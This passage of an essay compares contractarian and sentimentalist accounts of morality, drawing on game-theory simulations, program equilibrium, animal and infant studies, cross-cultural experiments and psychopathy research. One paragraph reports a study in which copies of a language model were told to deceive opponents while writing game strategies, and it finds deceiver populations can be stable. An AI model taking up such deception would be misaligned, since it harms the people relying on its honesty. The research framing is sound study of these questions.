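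The reciprocal cooperator's rationality is also less certain than it appears from the table. When two of them meet, each will cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, and neither can establish that first. Philipps suggests a default rule that players with the same principle should cooperate, and Danielson had proposed a narrower rule of the same sort. The figures in the table are based on some such rule. Without one, two reciprocal cooperators might both defect, which would lower their average from 0.67 to 0.58, the same as the conditional cooperator's.

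Philipps attributes the problem to levels of reflection. Gauthier's player responds to what its partner will do, and Danielson's responds to its partner's rule. A third player could respond to rules like Danielson's, for instance by defecting against anyone who exploits the naive. There are 4 possible rules at Gauthier's level, 16 at Danielson's and 65,536 at the next. Philipps suspects that rationality and morality may coincide at one level and diverge again at the next. Danielson seems to have recognized part of this problem. *Rational Choice for Machines* quotes him as concluding that a player's interests are best served by "the manner in which he chooses these principles".

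### Chicken

Danielson also tested his players on Chicken, which takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Philipps gives a more useful example, of two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike as a storm tide approaches. Either farmer could strengthen the dike alone, but it would take a great deal of working time. If neither does, both lose everything. Mutual defection is now the worst result for each player, worth 0 on the same scale, while cooperating with a defector is worth 1/3.

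This reverses the value of standing firm. If a conditional cooperator refuses to work on the dike because his neighbour won't, he gets flooded, when he could have had 1/3 by doing all the work. His neighbour benefits from knowing this. In Chicken, the successful player is the one Philipps calls the Bully, who is tough with the soft and soft with the tough. A refined version of the Bully follows the same rule as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, except that it gives way to players who always defect. So a disposition that looks like principled reciprocity in one game is close to bullying in another, and an agent built to do well in the first would need little change to do well in the second.

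### Too many stable rules

In a later survey of the field, Danielson acknowledged that in his early work he had expected ethics to solve problems that are impossible according to game theory, such as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He credited the economist Ken Binmore and the philosopher Brian Skyrms with more modest expectations. They did not look for a uniquely rational strategy, because repeated games have infinitely many equilibria. For example, tit-for-tat is a good choice if enough others play it, and so is constant defection if everyone else defects.

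Many of the equilibria are unfair. Suppose Anna and Ben, the neighbours on the stream, play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely. Anna defects in every third round and otherwise cooperates, Ben always cooperates, and each would switch to permanent defection if the other broke this pattern. Anna averages 7/9 a round and Ben 4/9. Ben may resent this, but permanent defection would leave him with 1/3 a round, so he should put up with it if the game is likely to go on long enough. The arrangement is as stable as one in which both always cooperate and get 2/3.

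The same thing can happen in Skyrms's simulations of evolving populations of bargainers. The bargainers meet in pairs and each demands part of a cake. If their demands add up to more than the whole, both get nothing. A population is stable if everyone demands half, but also if half the people demand two-thirds and the rest demand one-third. In the mixed population, each kind averages a third of a cake, while a newcomer who demanded half would average only a quarter.

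This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive morality from rational choice alone. The models exclude some rules, such as unconditional cooperation in a population with many defectors. Which of the remaining rules a society ends up with depends on where it started, and nothing in the models shows that it ought to have started somewhere else. Danielson reports in his survey that such simulations tend to favour reciprocity and fairness over altruism. This tendency varies with who meets whom and how people copy success.

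### Programs that read one another

Danielson's players anticipated the idea of program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz named in a 2004 paper. Each person submits a program that can read the other's code, and the two programs are in equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of the program described earlier, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, are in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more tolerant version that checks whether the other program functions in the same way.

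A subtler design searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other, rather than waiting forever, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs can prove this much about themselves, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove that they both cooperate. Mihály Bárász and colleagues worked this out in a 2014 paper. They also described another proof-based program that cooperates with the first kind but, like Danielson's monster, exploits unconditional cooperators.

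Another design usually simulates its opponent, rather than relying on proofs, and copies the simulated move. With a small probability, it skips the simulation and cooperates. When two of these programs meet, each simulation contains another until one cooperates without simulating. Each simulation above it then copies that move, so both programs cooperate.

All of this worked less well in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs could read each other's source code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

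Language models have made it easier to work out what an unfamiliar program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled.

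They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play for them. After each match, each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. They told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to calculate which kinds would spread in a large population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, where taking the other player's coin hurts them more than it helps you, the plain score-maximisers took over. The many-equilibria reply therefore applies to these agents too. The programs also read their opponents' code less after the first match and came to rely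 on something like tit-for-tat, a strategy that would have appeared many times in the model's training text.

Glass ran a tournament in which the strategies were short documents in plain English instead of code, and used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to determine what each one implied. One player, the dictator, read the other's document and then either shared a sum equally or kept it all. The two players then swapped roles. Glass assumed that extra money is worth less the more a player has, so receiving half the sum benefited one player about five times as much as giving it up hurt the other.

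Mirror, which shares with any strategy that would share with it, finished first of nine strategies. The second-place strategy scored less than a tenth of one per cent lower on Glass's scoring formula. It takes from unconditional cooperators and from any other strategy it classes as too generous to defectors. Four of the strategies it took from kept sharing with it.

The third-placed strategy, Chivalry, is an answer to Danielson. It treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator, so it punishes those who exploit the innocent. Philipps had suggested that such a rule was possible. Glass calculates that, with his payoffs, exploiting the innocent is profitable only if they outnumber protectors by more than five to one. The moral monster therefore succeeded in 1992 partly because no other strategy responded to what it did to third parties. Chivalry needs no feelings to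 punish exploiters, although people who do the same usually describe themselves as indignant.

In all these games, players can read each other's code or documents in full. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) relaxes that assumption. Its programs receive a belief about the other program, which may fit several different programs, and this makes them much closer to Gauthier's translucent people. The paper also gives the theory foundations that a computer can check. Agents may not need to read each other in full, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate.

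### Feelings as commitments

People cannot publish their source code, but they do show their emotions. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions solve the problem Gauthier had tried to solve by reasoning. A man who would feel wretched about cheating is a good partner even when he could cheat safely. Thieves have reason to avoid a woman who would be angry enough to spend more on pursuing them than the stolen goods are worth. Gauthier stopped defending the execution of failed threats, but angry people carry them out anyway, which is why others take their anger seriously. Frank thought that such feelings benefit the people who have them only because others can detect them, and that others can detect them because signs of emotion, such as blushing, are hard to fake.

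In his model, feeling sustains honesty but, unexpectedly, never eliminates defectors. The earlier payoffs can illustrate this. Suppose that cooperators can identify one another with certainty, but that checking reduces their payoff by 1/6. Those who check pair up and get 2/3 less 1/6, or 1/2, while defectors are left with each other and get 1/3, so cooperators multiply. Once cooperators make up more than three-quarters of the population, however, checking is no longer worthwhile, because a cooperator who trusts everybody expects more than 1/2. Defectors can then exploit cooperators who don't check, and they multiply in turn. The population settles at three cooperators to every defector.

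Frank's theory assumes that signs of emotion are hard to fake. If defectors could easily produce a sincere-looking blush, checking for one would be useless and cooperation would collapse. Frank had some evidence that people can identify defectors. In a study with two psychologists, he found that students who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance who would defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. His theory therefore fills in a step that Gauthier left open, by explaining why honest people might recognise each other more often than cheats fool them. It does not show that the recognisable state has to be an emotion, since readable code could serve the same purpose.

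### Simulated guilt

In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2017), Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues simulate guilt in agents that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent counts its own offences. When the count reaches a threshold, a guilt-prone agent has to relieve its guilt, for example by apologising or punishing itself, which lowers its payoff.

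Guilt of this kind did not spread when agents relieved it regardless of whom they had wronged. Agents that felt no guilt, or did nothing about it, easily outcompeted them because they incurred no penalty. Cooperation took hold when agents acted on their guilt only if the other player was also prone to guilt and ready to make amends. Later work by Theodor Cimpeanu, Pereira and The Anh Han found that guilt survives over a wider range of costs when agents interact mainly with neighbours in a network, because guilt-prone agents can cluster together and are less exposed to exploiters.

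This is awkward for both traditions. A sentimentalist can point out that a state resembling guilt made cooperation stable among agents that would otherwise have defected. But it did so only when agents limited their guilt to others who also felt it, much as Gauthier's constrained maximiser limits cooperation to others disposed to cooperate. People sometimes feel guilt towards those who have never felt any. The "guilt" in these programs is also just a counter, a threshold and a deduction. If the simulations bear on human evolution, they bear on what guilt does, and any state with the same effects would have spread equally well.

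### Agents trained on moral rewards

The agents in these simulations inherit their dispositions. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi instead studied agents that learn by trial and error, in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A selfish learner's reward is its own payoff from the game. Among the moral learners, a utilitarian one gets the sum of both players' payoffs, and one based on duty is penalised for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Others, modelled on virtues, are rewarded for equal outcomes or for being kind.

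The utilitarian reward removes the dilemma, because a utilitarian learner does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. It gets 4/3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting when its partner cooperates, and 1 for cooperating and 2/3 for defecting when its partner defects. It therefore learns to cooperate, and a selfish partner can learn to exploit it. The duty-based learner isn't penalised for defecting against a defector, so it doesn't have this weakness built in. Tennant and colleagues found that some kinds of moral learner could steer selfish ones towards more cooperative behaviour.

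They later applied similar rewards to a small language model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The training could make the model unlearn a selfish strategy it had already acquired, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

In these experiments the designers supplied the moral concern by writing it into the reward. Hume might have been content with that, since he also thought that reasoning serves ends it did not choose, and the learners do reason their way to decent conduct once they have a decent end. But the experiments cannot explain why a self-interested agent, or its owner, would want such a reward. An owner interested only in money would pick Danielson's reciprocal cooperator for a market full of trusting customers, over his other three players and Tennant's learners.

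## Evidence from animals, infants and societies

Tennant's learners became kind because their designers rewarded kindness. Patricia Churchland explains how animals could have come to find kindness rewarding without a designer. In *2016 AAAS Induction*, a speech to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Churchland (2020) starts with the food needs of the first warm-blooded animals. They could forage at night, when reptiles were sluggish, but gram for gram they had to eat ten times as much as reptiles. Natural selection favoured those that could learn. Females had fewer young, and the young began life with immature brains that could adapt to their surroundings. The cortex, which sits on top of the older brain structures for drives and emotions, developed as part of this change.

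An animal whose brain is still forming can't feed or defend itself. In the second step of Churchland's account, selection modified the circuits that made a mother look after herself so that she also looked after her young. Mother rats, which already felt pain when they were hungry or hurt, came to feel it when separated from their pups, and to feel pleasure when they got them back. Later genetic changes extended this concern to mates, kin, friends and sometimes strangers.

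The third step is learning norms. Mammals have a reward system that connects the basal ganglia, an old part of the brain involved in habits, with the newer frontal cortex. This system makes approval feel good and disapproval feel bad. The young copy their parents and siblings, often without noticing, and learn to hold back from some things and do others even to their own disadvantage. They develop something like a conscience as they absorb these practices and solve the social problems that the practices don't cover. In *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values* (2015), Churchland adds the ability to recognise what others feel and want to these capacities, and says that none of them is unique to humans.

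In Churchland's account, care first benefited newborns, who have nothing to offer in return. Contractarians have trouble giving such creatures moral standing, but if Churchland is right, concern for the helpless came before any bargain. Her third step is the least secure. In *The Nature of Moral Motivation* (2019), she says that most details of the brain's wiring are still unknown, and that neuroscientists don't understand how caring, reward and knowledge of norms combine to let someone judge when to tell a lie.

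### Voles and oxytocin

Much of the evidence about attachment comes from prairie voles, North American rodents that form lasting pairs. Only about 4 to 9 per cent of mammal species do this. In the standard test, a vole can choose between its mate and a stranger of the opposite sex, and a bonded vole spends most of the time with its mate. Closely related species that don't form pairs have a different pattern of brain receptors for oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in birth and breastfeeding.

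*Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022) reviews the experiments that made oxytocin famous. Drugs that blocked oxytocin disrupted bonding, and extra oxytocin made voles bond in conditions where they normally wouldn't. Oxytocin can also prompt mothering. Churchland reports that injecting it into the brain of a virgin ewe is enough to make her huddle over a lamb and nudge it to suckle.

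Then two groups used gene editing to breed voles with no oxytocin receptor. After a week with a partner, these voles still preferred that partner to a stranger. Perhaps the earlier drugs had also acted on something besides the receptor. Or perhaps voles that have never had the receptor develop another way to form the same bond, while a drug given in adulthood comes too late for them to do so.

The receptor does affect how bonding begins. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, while voles met. Females without the receptor spent less time than normal females investigating a new male and sitting beside him. Males without it were friendlier than normal males towards a new female, and none struck her. Once the females without the receptor had bonded,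 their brains responded to their partners much as those of normal females did.

The evidence in humans is weaker. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who had inhaled oxytocin trusted strangers with more money. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, six studies had failed to replicate this by 2015. The original paper's senior author then joined a team that ran a large replication and concluded in 2020 that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Churchland herself had warned that little is known about oxytocin in the human brain, partly because the hormone doesn't easily reach the brain from the nose.

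These findings do little to weaken her second step, which requires evolved circuits for attachment but no particular molecule. Berendzen and Manoli suggest that selection may have protected pair bonding so well that it survives the loss of a gene that normally regulates it. The findings also slightly support philosophers who identify a feeling by what it does, since the same attachment can apparently develop with different chemistry. But the experiments were on voles, so they can't show whether something without a living body could form an attachment.

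### Comforting a victim

An animal can be attached to its mate without caring that another animal is in trouble. In *Helping behavior in prairie voles*, Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues (2022) soaked a vole in water and let another vole open a door so it could reach a safe area. The helpers learned to open the door faster over the sessions, but not when the other vole was dry. Prairie voles also groom companions that have been stressed, and *A narrative review on oxytocin* reports that this behaviour depends on oxytocin.

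Researchers studying apes have mostly looked at what happens after fights. They call it consolation when a bystander approaches the victim unprompted and touches, embraces or grooms it. *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities* (Webb, Romero and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 3,000 conflicts among 44 chimpanzees over nearly a decade. Some chimpanzees consoled much more than others, even after accounting for their general sociability. Among the 22 that the team could follow across life stages, those that consoled most when younger tended to do so when older, with a correlation of 0.61.

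Adults consoled less than infants did. Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, found a similar pattern among 36 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where juveniles were more likely to console than adults. This is hard to reconcile with the view that comforting others requires a sophisticated understanding of their minds. Webb and colleagues suggest that young apes may console more for reasons other than greater concern for others, for instance because they are less choosy about their company or have older relatives to protect them if the fight restarts.

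The bystander's aim is harder to establish. Palagi and Norscia (2013), in *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin*, used ten years of observations to test several possibilities. Unsolicited comfort reduced the victim's anxiety and came mostly from kin, then friends. But victims could calm down even if the bystanders were only trying to calm themselves. As *Monkey see, monkey feel?* points out, fights are stressful to watch, and grooming relaxes the groomer too. It also lists species in which researchers looked for consolation and didn't find it, including baboons and Japanese macaques. *Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation* adds that most study designs leave room for other explanations.

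The suggestion that chimpanzees comfort others to calm themselves resembles Hobbes's explanation of his own charity. His friend John Aubrey recorded that when someone asked Hobbes why he had given money to a beggar, he said that the old man's misery had pained him and that giving relieved them both. I doubt that the self-calming explanation helps the egoist much. A chimpanzee that wanted only to feel better could move away from the screaming victim. If it is disposed to feel better by comforting the victim, it already has something like sympathy in Hume's sense. Hume would also have expected the partiality towards kin and friends. These studies therefore give some support to the sentimentalist account of where concern comes from, but they report nothing like the correction that lets a person judge a stranger's case fairly.

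### Cucumbers and grapes

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported what looked like a sense of fairness in capuchin monkeys. Two monkeys sat side by side and took turns exchanging a token for food. When both got cucumber, they usually cooperated. When one got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the other often refused to hand over its token or rejected the cucumber.

The results came from only five females. The monkeys also refused more often when the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage, so they may just have been disappointed, because seeing a grape may make cucumber less appealing whoever gets the grape. Later experimenters added controls for this, with mixed results. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists positive reports in capuchins, macaques, chimpanzees and dogs, among others, but other teams found no inequity aversion.

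Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, obtained the original data from 23 studies of inequity aversion, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. Animals refused slightly more often when a partner did better, but the difference was too uncertain to count as an effect. They also refused more often when they could see better food, but in those trials it made no difference whether a partner got it. The result was the same for chimpanzees and capuchins considered separately. Of seven eligible studies whose data the team couldn't get, only one had reported a positive result. However, their method left out the dog studies, which measure something different and have often found an effect.

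A few months later, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) reported an exception in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. They tested six bonobos and pooled the results with those of an earlier study, for nine in all. The odds that a bonobo would hand over its token were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got something better. Both foods stayed in view throughout, so the sight of a grape alone can't explain the difference. But in a second experiment, the bonobos objected to a better-fed partner when a machine handed out the food and not when a human did. Radovanović and colleagues say they can't explain this.

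Even a clear positive result would not show fairness as people understand it. An animal that resents getting less than its partner might be happy to get more. *Inequity aversion in dogs* also points out that a monkey that refuses its cucumber doesn't deprive its partner of the grape, so refusing leaves the two more unequal. By contrast, Ritov and colleagues report that in every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give something up to reject a share smaller than someone else's. The animal evidence is stronger for care than for fairness, which suggests that the two may have separate histories.

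### Infants and the hill

If infants judged others before anyone could have taught them to, that would suggest part of moral evaluation is inborn. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published an experiment that seemed to show this. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the infant both characters. All twelve six-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did fourteen of sixteen ten-month-olds. Infants had no preference when the climber was an object without eyes that didn't move by itself, so they didn't seem to be choosing the helper merely because they liked upward pushes.

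Other laboratories had trouble replicating this result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) showed infants animated films of the scene, after getting detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of the 32 infants chose the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats well-known infant experiments in many laboratories. For *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and could use the results of 567. In the version with a climber, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, and in the version with an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. In the original experiment, 26 of 28 infants (93 per cent) had chosen the helper. With samples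 this size, the consortium would almost certainly have detected a preference half as strong.

The question is still open for other methods. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, from July 2026, used a scene with a ball instead of a hill and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. The infants looked more at helpers. Looking may be a more sensitive measure, since an infant reaches only once and may do so for many reasons. It is also harder to interpret, because people look longer both at things they like and at things that puzzle them. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which reviews a decade of ManyBabies projects, concludes that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples alone won't fix the methods.

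Churchland can accept the failed replications more easily than defenders of an inborn moral sense can. She thinks infants begin with a capacity for attachment and then learn what their group approves of, so her account doesn't require six-month-olds to judge hinderers. Even if the preference for helpers had replicated, it would have been weak evidence for an inborn moral sense, because an infant who reached for the helper might have been choosing a useful companion rather than approving of what it did.

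### Fair offers in fifteen societies

Economists study fairness in adults with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. But university students usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and they often reject offers below 20 per cent.

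*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Joseph Henrich and colleagues, 2001) reports results from this and similar games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. People did not behave as the selfish model predicts in any of the societies, but they differed far more than students do. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders rejected only one of the ten offers below 20 per cent. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt.

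A player's own sex, age or wealth explained little of this. Two features of the societies explained about two-thirds of the variation in average offers: how much people traded in markets, and how much they gained by working with people outside their families. Lamalera's whale hunters need large crews and have elaborate rules for dividing the catch, while a Machiguenga family can manage almost alone.

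Norms of sharing are strongest where people have most to gain from cooperation, which fits contractarianism. It is harder for a contractarian to explain why the players applied those norms in an anonymous game in which following them cost money. They seem to have brought habits from everyday life, as Churchland's account of learned norms would predict. With only fifteen societies, though, it is hard to tell whether trade made people fairer or whether people with fairer habits found it easier to trade.

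In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for what moral codes have in common. They searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' property. They found 962 passages in which people treated one of these as morally good or bad, and in 961 they treated it as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of anyone.

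This is strong evidence that people nearly everywhere approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation, because the coders searched for those seven behaviours and not for rules about food, sex or the dead. They also did not find every behaviour in every society. Some of what they counted as cooperation is far from what free and equal bargainers would choose. For example, a serf who defers to his lord helps to avoid a fight, but the lord sets the terms.

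### Choosing partners and being chosen

If care is old and widespread but fairness is mainly human, something in human evolution must have produced fairness. Michael Tomasello, in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), argues that it was interdependence. Perhaps 400,000 years ago, human ancestors came to rely on food that they could get only by working together. Each then had a selfish reason to care whether his partners were alive and well. Partners also learned that either of them could take either role in a hunt, and that the standards for a role were the same whoever took it. Tomasello thinks this led people to see one another as equally deserving and to feel that they owed it to their partners to do their part. Later, as groups grew and competed, these understandings between partners became norms for everyone in the group.

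Some of his evidence comes from experiments in which two children pull ropes to get toys and one of them ends up with more than her share. Three-year-olds are more likely to even out the toys if they had to pull together than if they worked side by side or simply found the toys. Chimpanzees in a similar set-up share no more after working together than they do otherwise.

*A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber, 2013) gives a larger role to competition. People can choose whom to work with. Someone who takes too much loses partners to people who take less, and someone who takes too little gets exploited. This should push shares towards equality. Suppose two people can catch ten fish together, and luck decides which of them proposes the split. If the other has no alternative partner, he should accept a single fish. But if he can leave and find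 a new partner, with an even chance of being the proposer next time, he can expect five fish on average, whatever split is customary. If he loses the equivalent of one fish by searching, he should refuse anything less than four. The less he loses by searching, the closer the lowest acceptable offer gets to half. Someone who contributes more will get better offers elsewhere, so he can hold out for a larger share.

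Gauthier's bargainers would arrive at similar terms by reasoning. Baumard and colleagues think that people behave as if they had made such a contract, although nobody did, because selection gave them a sense of fairness that matches its terms. They also think this sense is real and not disguised calculation. A person who calculated each time whether he could get away with cheating would sometimes get it wrong, and others would hear about it. The safest way to have a reputation for fairness is to value fairness for its own sake. Gauthier similarly argued for becoming a cooperator instead of pretending to be one, but he had to persuade each person to change, whereas if Baumard and colleagues are right, selection had already made most people cooperators.

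The theory combines a contractarian account of what fairness requires with a sentimentalist account of what moves people to be fair. It also fits the animal evidence reasonably well, since few animals live mainly by what they produce with freely chosen partners. Radovanović and colleagues use similar reasoning about partner choice to explain why bonobos might dislike unequal pay. The variation between societies is harder to explain. Baumard and colleagues reply that people everywhere apply the same sense of fairness but see the game differently. For instance, some may regard the money as the proposer's own, and others as shared by the two players. That may be true of the Machiguenga, but unless someone establishes beforehand how the players see the money, almost any offer could be made to fit the theory.

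The theory also shares a weakness with contractarian theories. In the fishing example, a man who could never be the proposer would get the same low offer from each new partner, so he would gain nothing by leaving. Selection for being a good partner gives nobody a reason to be fair to slaves, despised castes or people too ill to work. The care Churchland describes can extend to some of them, because it began with creatures that had nothing to offer, but mostly when they are somebody's child or friend.

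### Whether an origin can justify a norm

If people have an evolved sense of fairness that resembles a contract, that does not prove contractarianism right. They would find arguments from contracts persuasive whether or not those arguments were sound, so the resemblance explains the appeal of Gauthier's terms without giving anyone a further reason to accept them. Deference to superiors and favouritism towards kin probably evolved in a similar way, and few contractarians would defend those merely because they are old and widespread.

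A norm's lowly origin does not discredit it either. In a passage that TechTalks quotes, Churchland says that honesty and decency remain admirable "regardless of their humble origins". She also insists that neurobiology explains only the platform on which human morality rests. She told the American Academy that people still need "negotiation, compromise, good sense, and practical wisdom" to decide between particular rules. Contractarians have tried to describe the negotiation and compromise.

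The farmer bound for Florida might conclude from this research that any unease he feels about leaving evolved for people who had to keep living in the district. If he accepts that explanation, he could leave, or he could still stay because he thinks he owes his neighbour the help.

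## People with reduced moral feeling

Some people in the farmer's position would feel no unease about leaving. Psychologists use the term psychopathy for a cluster of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared psychopaths to colour-blind people. Cleckley thought a psychopath can repeat moral words and say he understands them, but has no way of realising that he doesn't. If he was right, psychopaths should make poor moral judgements as well as behave badly.

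Psychopaths' bad conduct proves little by itself, because it is partly how they are identified. Clinicians usually assess psychopathy with a twenty-item checklist that includes juvenile delinquency and criminal versatility as well as lack of remorse. Psychopaths' answers to moral questions are more informative.

### Moral and conventional wrongs

Children as young as three distinguish between wrongs that depend on somebody's authority and wrongs that don't. As Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, they think talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this task to ten psychopaths and ten other people, and reported that the psychopaths did not distinguish between the two kinds of wrong. He attributed this to a lack of empathy. Someone who isn't troubled by a victim's distress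 may not see why hitting differs from talking out of turn.

According to Levy, the psychopaths tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, no matter who permitted it. This was an odd mistake, because on Blair's theory they might instead have treated hitting as a mere breach of etiquette. Offenders who wanted to seem reformed might well condemn every transgression.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced-choice version of the task that left less room for strategic answers. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

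Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam had already found something similar in 115 adolescent offenders. In *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (2010), they report that boys with high, medium and low psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional wrongs equally well under normal rules, but the high scorers tended to see both as more permissible.

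Blair's 1995 result, which some philosophers rely on, is based on ten people, and Blair himself could not fully replicate it in either adults or children. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, notes that by May 2019 other works had cited the original paper 1,723 times, but the two follow-ups only 346 and 163 times.

### Dilemmas

Other studies use dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. The harm may be done at a distance, such as by flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, or hands-on, such as by pushing a man off a footbridge. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), put 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. All three groups accepted hands-on harm less often than harm at a distance, and they did not differ reliably in their answers.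 The psychopaths did seem to have muted emotions, since a stressful task significantly raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other men but not in them.

With only 14 psychopaths, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The psychopaths approved of hands-on harm more often on average in eight of the eleven dilemmas where it would benefit others, and in four of those eight the difference was 20 to 40 per cent. The men were also asked "Would you...?", and a man can say he would push someone while thinking it wrong. The experiment measured only their answers, so the second half of the title, that psychopaths don't care, rests on their diagnoses and criminal records.

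Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 people in total. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. Psychopathy therefore accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers and about 1 per cent of the variation in reasoning. These figures may be too high, since the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones.

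The analysis counted a choice as unusual if it sacrificed one person to save more. By that standard, a philosopher who sincerely believed in saving the greatest number would seem morally impaired. Fewer than a tenth of the participants came from prisons or forensic hospitals, and most of the others were students or members of the public who had rated their own traits. So the analysis mainly shows that somewhat callous people judge much as everyone else does, and it is weaker evidence about the people Cleckley described.

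The usual tests also seem to miss some of the moral differences linked to psychopathy. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that four components of psychopathy were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which a total score would hide. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and that the deficit appears when people judge acts that cause emotional distress. When Marshall and colleagues separately pooled questionnaires about which considerations matter morally, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26).

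In a 2020 review, Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths agreed with Marshall and colleagues that there is little evidence that psychopaths have a profound moral impairment. But Larsen argues that this doesn't refute sentimentalism, because psychopaths' emotions are weak, not absent. He compares them to people with poor eyesight. Someone who feels only a slight aversion to murder can still tell that it is wrong, so a yes-or-no question won't show that he minds it less. Larsen suggests asking instead which wrongs are serious enough to be illegal, and expects psychopaths to name fewer.

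His explanation fits Dolan and Fullam's adolescents, who made the usual distinction but judged acts on both sides of it more leniently. It also makes sentimentalism hard to test on psychopaths, since a sentimentalist can attribute any normal verdict to whatever feeling remains. A rationalist faces a similar limit, because people with some feeling left can't show how a being with none would judge.

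### Whose verdict is it?

A bolder way to defend sentimentalism is to deny that psychopaths' moral verdicts are really their own. Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, argues that many of these verdicts are "second-order" judgements, statements that a psychopath makes because he knows what the people around him approve of. On this view, a genuine moral judgement would express the speaker's own feelings and influence what he does.

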